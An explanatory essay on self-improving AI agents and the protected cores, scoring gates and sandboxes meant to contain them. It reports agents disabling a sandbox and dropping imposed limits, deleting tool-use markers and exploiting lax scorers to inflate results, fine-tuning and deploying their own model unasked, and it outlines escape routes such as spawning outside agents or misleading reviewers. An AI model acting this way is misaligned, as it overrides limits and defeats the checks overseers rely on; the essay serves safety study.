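Here s is the task's starting program, I(s) is the improver's version of it, and u is the task's scoring function. GPT-4 itself did not change.

Over the first few rounds, the improver got better at a puzzle about finding a pattern in unreliable data. One improved version also did better on five other tasks, raising the score on a set of logic puzzles from 21% to 75%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average results got worse.

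Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote some of the improver's limits, such as how many times it could call the model, into the code that GPT-4 was rewriting. GPT-4 often left these limits out "for simplification". Versions that ignored the limits also scored better, so the improver kept those versions. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the description of the limits out of the editable code.

They also tested a sandbox that a single setting in the improver could turn off. Of 10,000 new versions that GPT-4 wrote, about 42 ran code outside the sandbox. Adding a comment that warned GPT-4 not to change the setting did not help. About 46 versions then ran code outside the sandbox, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In its comments in the new code, GPT-4 usually gave efficiency as the reason for turning off the sandbox.

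A scoring fault also gave one improved program a reported accuracy of more than 1,000%, because the program returned its answers in a different arrangement from the one the scoring function was written to handle. For example, a function meant to compare 20 predictions with 20 correct answers in pairs might instead compare every prediction with every answer. If 220 of the 400 comparisons match, dividing by 20 gives an accuracy of 1,100%.

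### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

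1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

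The mail program discarded any change that lowered its total. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such changes because they may lead to something better. Two ancestors of its best agent had scored lower than their parents.

Parents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give a formula for a similar rule in a later version of the system:

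weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of children)

Here m is the average score of the three best agents. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.4 but has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to choose it.

The first agent solved 20% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing problems in real Python projects, and the best agent solved 50%. Most of the changes were practical, such as replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The improvements also raised the score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%.

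On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full set. A search that picks the agents with the highest scores on a small set of tasks tends to favour those that happen to suit those tasks.

The agents could not edit the model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, which together formed a protected core. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the selection rule fixed mainly to save computing power rather than for safety, and they suggest letting agents edit both in future.

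In another experiment, they used the system to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had not used. The checking code relied on markers that the agent's harness recorded whenever the agent used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking code was intact and hidden from the agent, but it depended on records that the agent could edit. EURISKO's credit system had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the checking code. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

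### What later systems can change

Several groups have built on the Darwin Gödel Machine or developed similar agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one, SICA, that edits its entire Python codebase. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SICA's score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks as rising from 17% to 53%, and lists a score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. The groups used different models and samples, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods.

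*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more evidence about their mistakes. An agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. If two failures have a common cause, comparing them narrows down where the fault could be.

*Hyperagents* made the improvement process itself editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine had used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure, and some added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. These additions also helped when the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems.

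| System | What agents can change | What stays fixed | Reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Model, tests, archive rules, choice of parents | SWE-bench: 20% to 50%. Polyglot: 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Harness | Model, tests, rules for the search | Polyglot: 50.8% to 93.3% |
| Hyperagents | Harness, including the procedure for improving it | Model, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7%. Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper: 0% to 71% |

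The first hyperagent scored zero at predicting acceptances because it answered in the wrong format, so part of that gain came from fixing the format.

All three systems keep the tests outside the part that agents can change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that a fixed test can become too easy or reward the wrong thing. Its evaluators can therefore change, but a new evaluator has to pass a check against known correct answers. Those answers replace the evaluator as the fixed core.

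There is also a practical reason to keep some outside check. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) likewise identifies independent validation as a central constraint. The survey found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

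### The Infinity Machine's kernel

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the clearest recent attempt to build a protected core into a self-improving agent. The system works on research problems whose answers a program can check. Ganesan, an independent researcher, divided it into an editable "genome" and a kernel that the agent cannot write to.

The genome contains the agent's prompts, tools, skills and notes, along with the procedure for improving them. The kernel contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, spending limits, the archive and the gate that approves changes. Ganesan's rule was that the genome should contain anything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change, unless changing it would let the agent alter its own score.

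An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 works on a problem in a new sandbox for up to about an hour. It can write and run programs there, but the sandbox does not contain the kernel's code, the hidden data or any passwords. When the agent finishes, the kernel scores its solution in a separate sandbox. The kernel also keeps its own record of the tools the agent used instead of relying on the agent's report. The agent that cheated in the Darwin Gödel Machine controlled such a record.

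A second agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, can propose changes to the genome. Each proposal has to pass several checks:

- It may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. If even one byte of a kernel file differs, the kernel rejects the proposal before testing it.
- Its scores may not fall by more than 0.03, either on the tasks used to develop changes or on a separate set.
- It may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
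- If its score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review it before the system uses it.

The last check exists because a very large gain may come from a scoring fault. For example, a reviewer would have noticed the mail program's false score of 9,999. But four changes that each added 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4 without any review.

Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the gate. It added four pieces of advice to the agent's notes, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the score on the other stayed at 1.000, but the cost roughly doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. Since scores could not exceed 1, no change could have gained enough on these tasks to trigger a review. The gate enforced its cost limit, but this single case is little evidence of how it would handle a change that exploited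 the scoring.

All of the system's discoveries therefore came from the original genome, including four that improved on the published state of the art in quantum information. Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems, and that changes he made by hand mattered more.

Like Lenat's remedy for EURISKO, the kernel prevents the program from changing how credit is awarded, but Ganesan also explains what the kernel contains and how the system enforces this restriction.

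### Accurate scores for the wrong thing

Four times, the agents got unearned scores by exploiting a scoring program that was too lenient, usually within one round of attempts. They did not need to alter the kernel to do this.

One task was to build a neural network that could add 10-digit numbers using as few parameters as possible. An agent moved four parameters into the surrounding code as ordinary constants, which the scoring program did not count. The agent then reported a network with one parameter, although it had five under a stricter count.

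In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets, which dim a star slightly when they pass in front of it. Some agents submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. Ganesan added limits to rule these out. An agent then noticed that the new version gave extra credit for events seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

Ganesan acknowledges that two of the scoring programs were exploitable for a full round before he fixed them. Of the 104 attempts recorded in the main experiments, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but in eight of those at least part of the gain came from a faulty scoring program. Hidden test data helps when an agent has tailored its answer to examples it can see, but not if the rule for scoring the hidden data has the same fault.

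In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it. Reading those reports was an easy way to find problems, though it works only if agents keep disclosing them.

Ganesan also tried letting agents choose a problem and write the scoring program. The kernel tested the program on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to find invalid solutions that it would accept, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. In one of three runs, the program ranked worse solutions higher. None of the checks detected the error, because they tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and not whether it ranked them correctly. Locking the scoring program would only have preserved the mistake, as with the mail program's scoring routine.

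### Protected settings in coding agents

Coding agents in everyday use have a smaller protected core. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent, Codex, can normally write to the project folder it is working in, but some folders inside that folder are read-only. These include one that holds Codex's own settings and one that belongs to Git, a tool that records versions of code and can run scripts automatically.

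Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has a similar list of protected locations, including most of the agent's settings folder. Claude Code prompts the user before changing files there, even if the user has chosen to accept ordinary edits automatically.

This protection stops an agent from giving itself new permissions by editing a file, as the mail program could by editing its permission table. But a project's instructions to the agent are often in ordinary files that the agent can edit, so it can still change what it reads in later sessions. Users can also turn the restrictions off.

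### An agent that replaced its own model

These protections assume that the builder has identified every file that affects the agent. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, showed how an ordinary repair could reach the model itself. Irregular set up a system in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate requests into a made-up query language, but it got every test query wrong.

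Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent concluded that the model was causing the errors, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which then powered the application and any later copies of the agent.

The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of installing a new model. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the tools and weights, and less likely when they had a clear way to fix the application instead. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole process less reliably. The experiments show that a routine request can lead to this kind of change, but not how often it happens in real companies.

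Irregular also showed that such a change could have effects beyond the repair. One updated model could repeat sensitive information without access to the original source, and another no longer refused something it had learned to refuse. Each change affected everything that used the shared model. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may change the model, and testing and approving any new version before deploying it. A company might have good reasons to let an agent train models and install software without meaning to let the agent replace its own model.

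### What a core outside the agent leaves open

A kernel like Ganesan's can protect its own files, calculate scores the agent cannot overwrite, and control which tools the agent may use. These protections depend on the sandbox, and a fault in the software that runs a container can let a program escape. *Lab self-investigations show AI agents improvising past their own guardrails* (Hsiao, 2026) summarizes reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models leaving their test environments during internal tests with reduced or no safeguards. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape or to read the hidden data, but he did not systematically search the records for them.

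An agent might also get around the core by renting a computer, downloading a model and starting a new agent there with different instructions. None of the original kernel's files would change, so its gate would have nothing to reject. Ganesan reduced this risk by keeping passwords out of the sandbox and turning off network access by default. Many commercial agents need passwords and network access to do their jobs, so their builders would have to limit what each password allows and watch for new agents.

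An agent could also mislead the people who approve changes, just as it could mislead the people who sign a secure boot update. When the Infinity Machine holds back a change with a large gain, the reviewer reads an explanation from the agent that proposed it. To judge the change independently, the reviewer would need to read the code and run separate tests, which takes longer as changes become more complicated.

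People can also change the kernel, and they may use AI to do it. Ganesan wrote the Infinity Machine's harness and scoring programs with help from Claude, and the agents inside the system were also Claude models. There is no sign that Claude weakened the kernel, but the restrictions on those agents did not apply to the assistant that helped write it.
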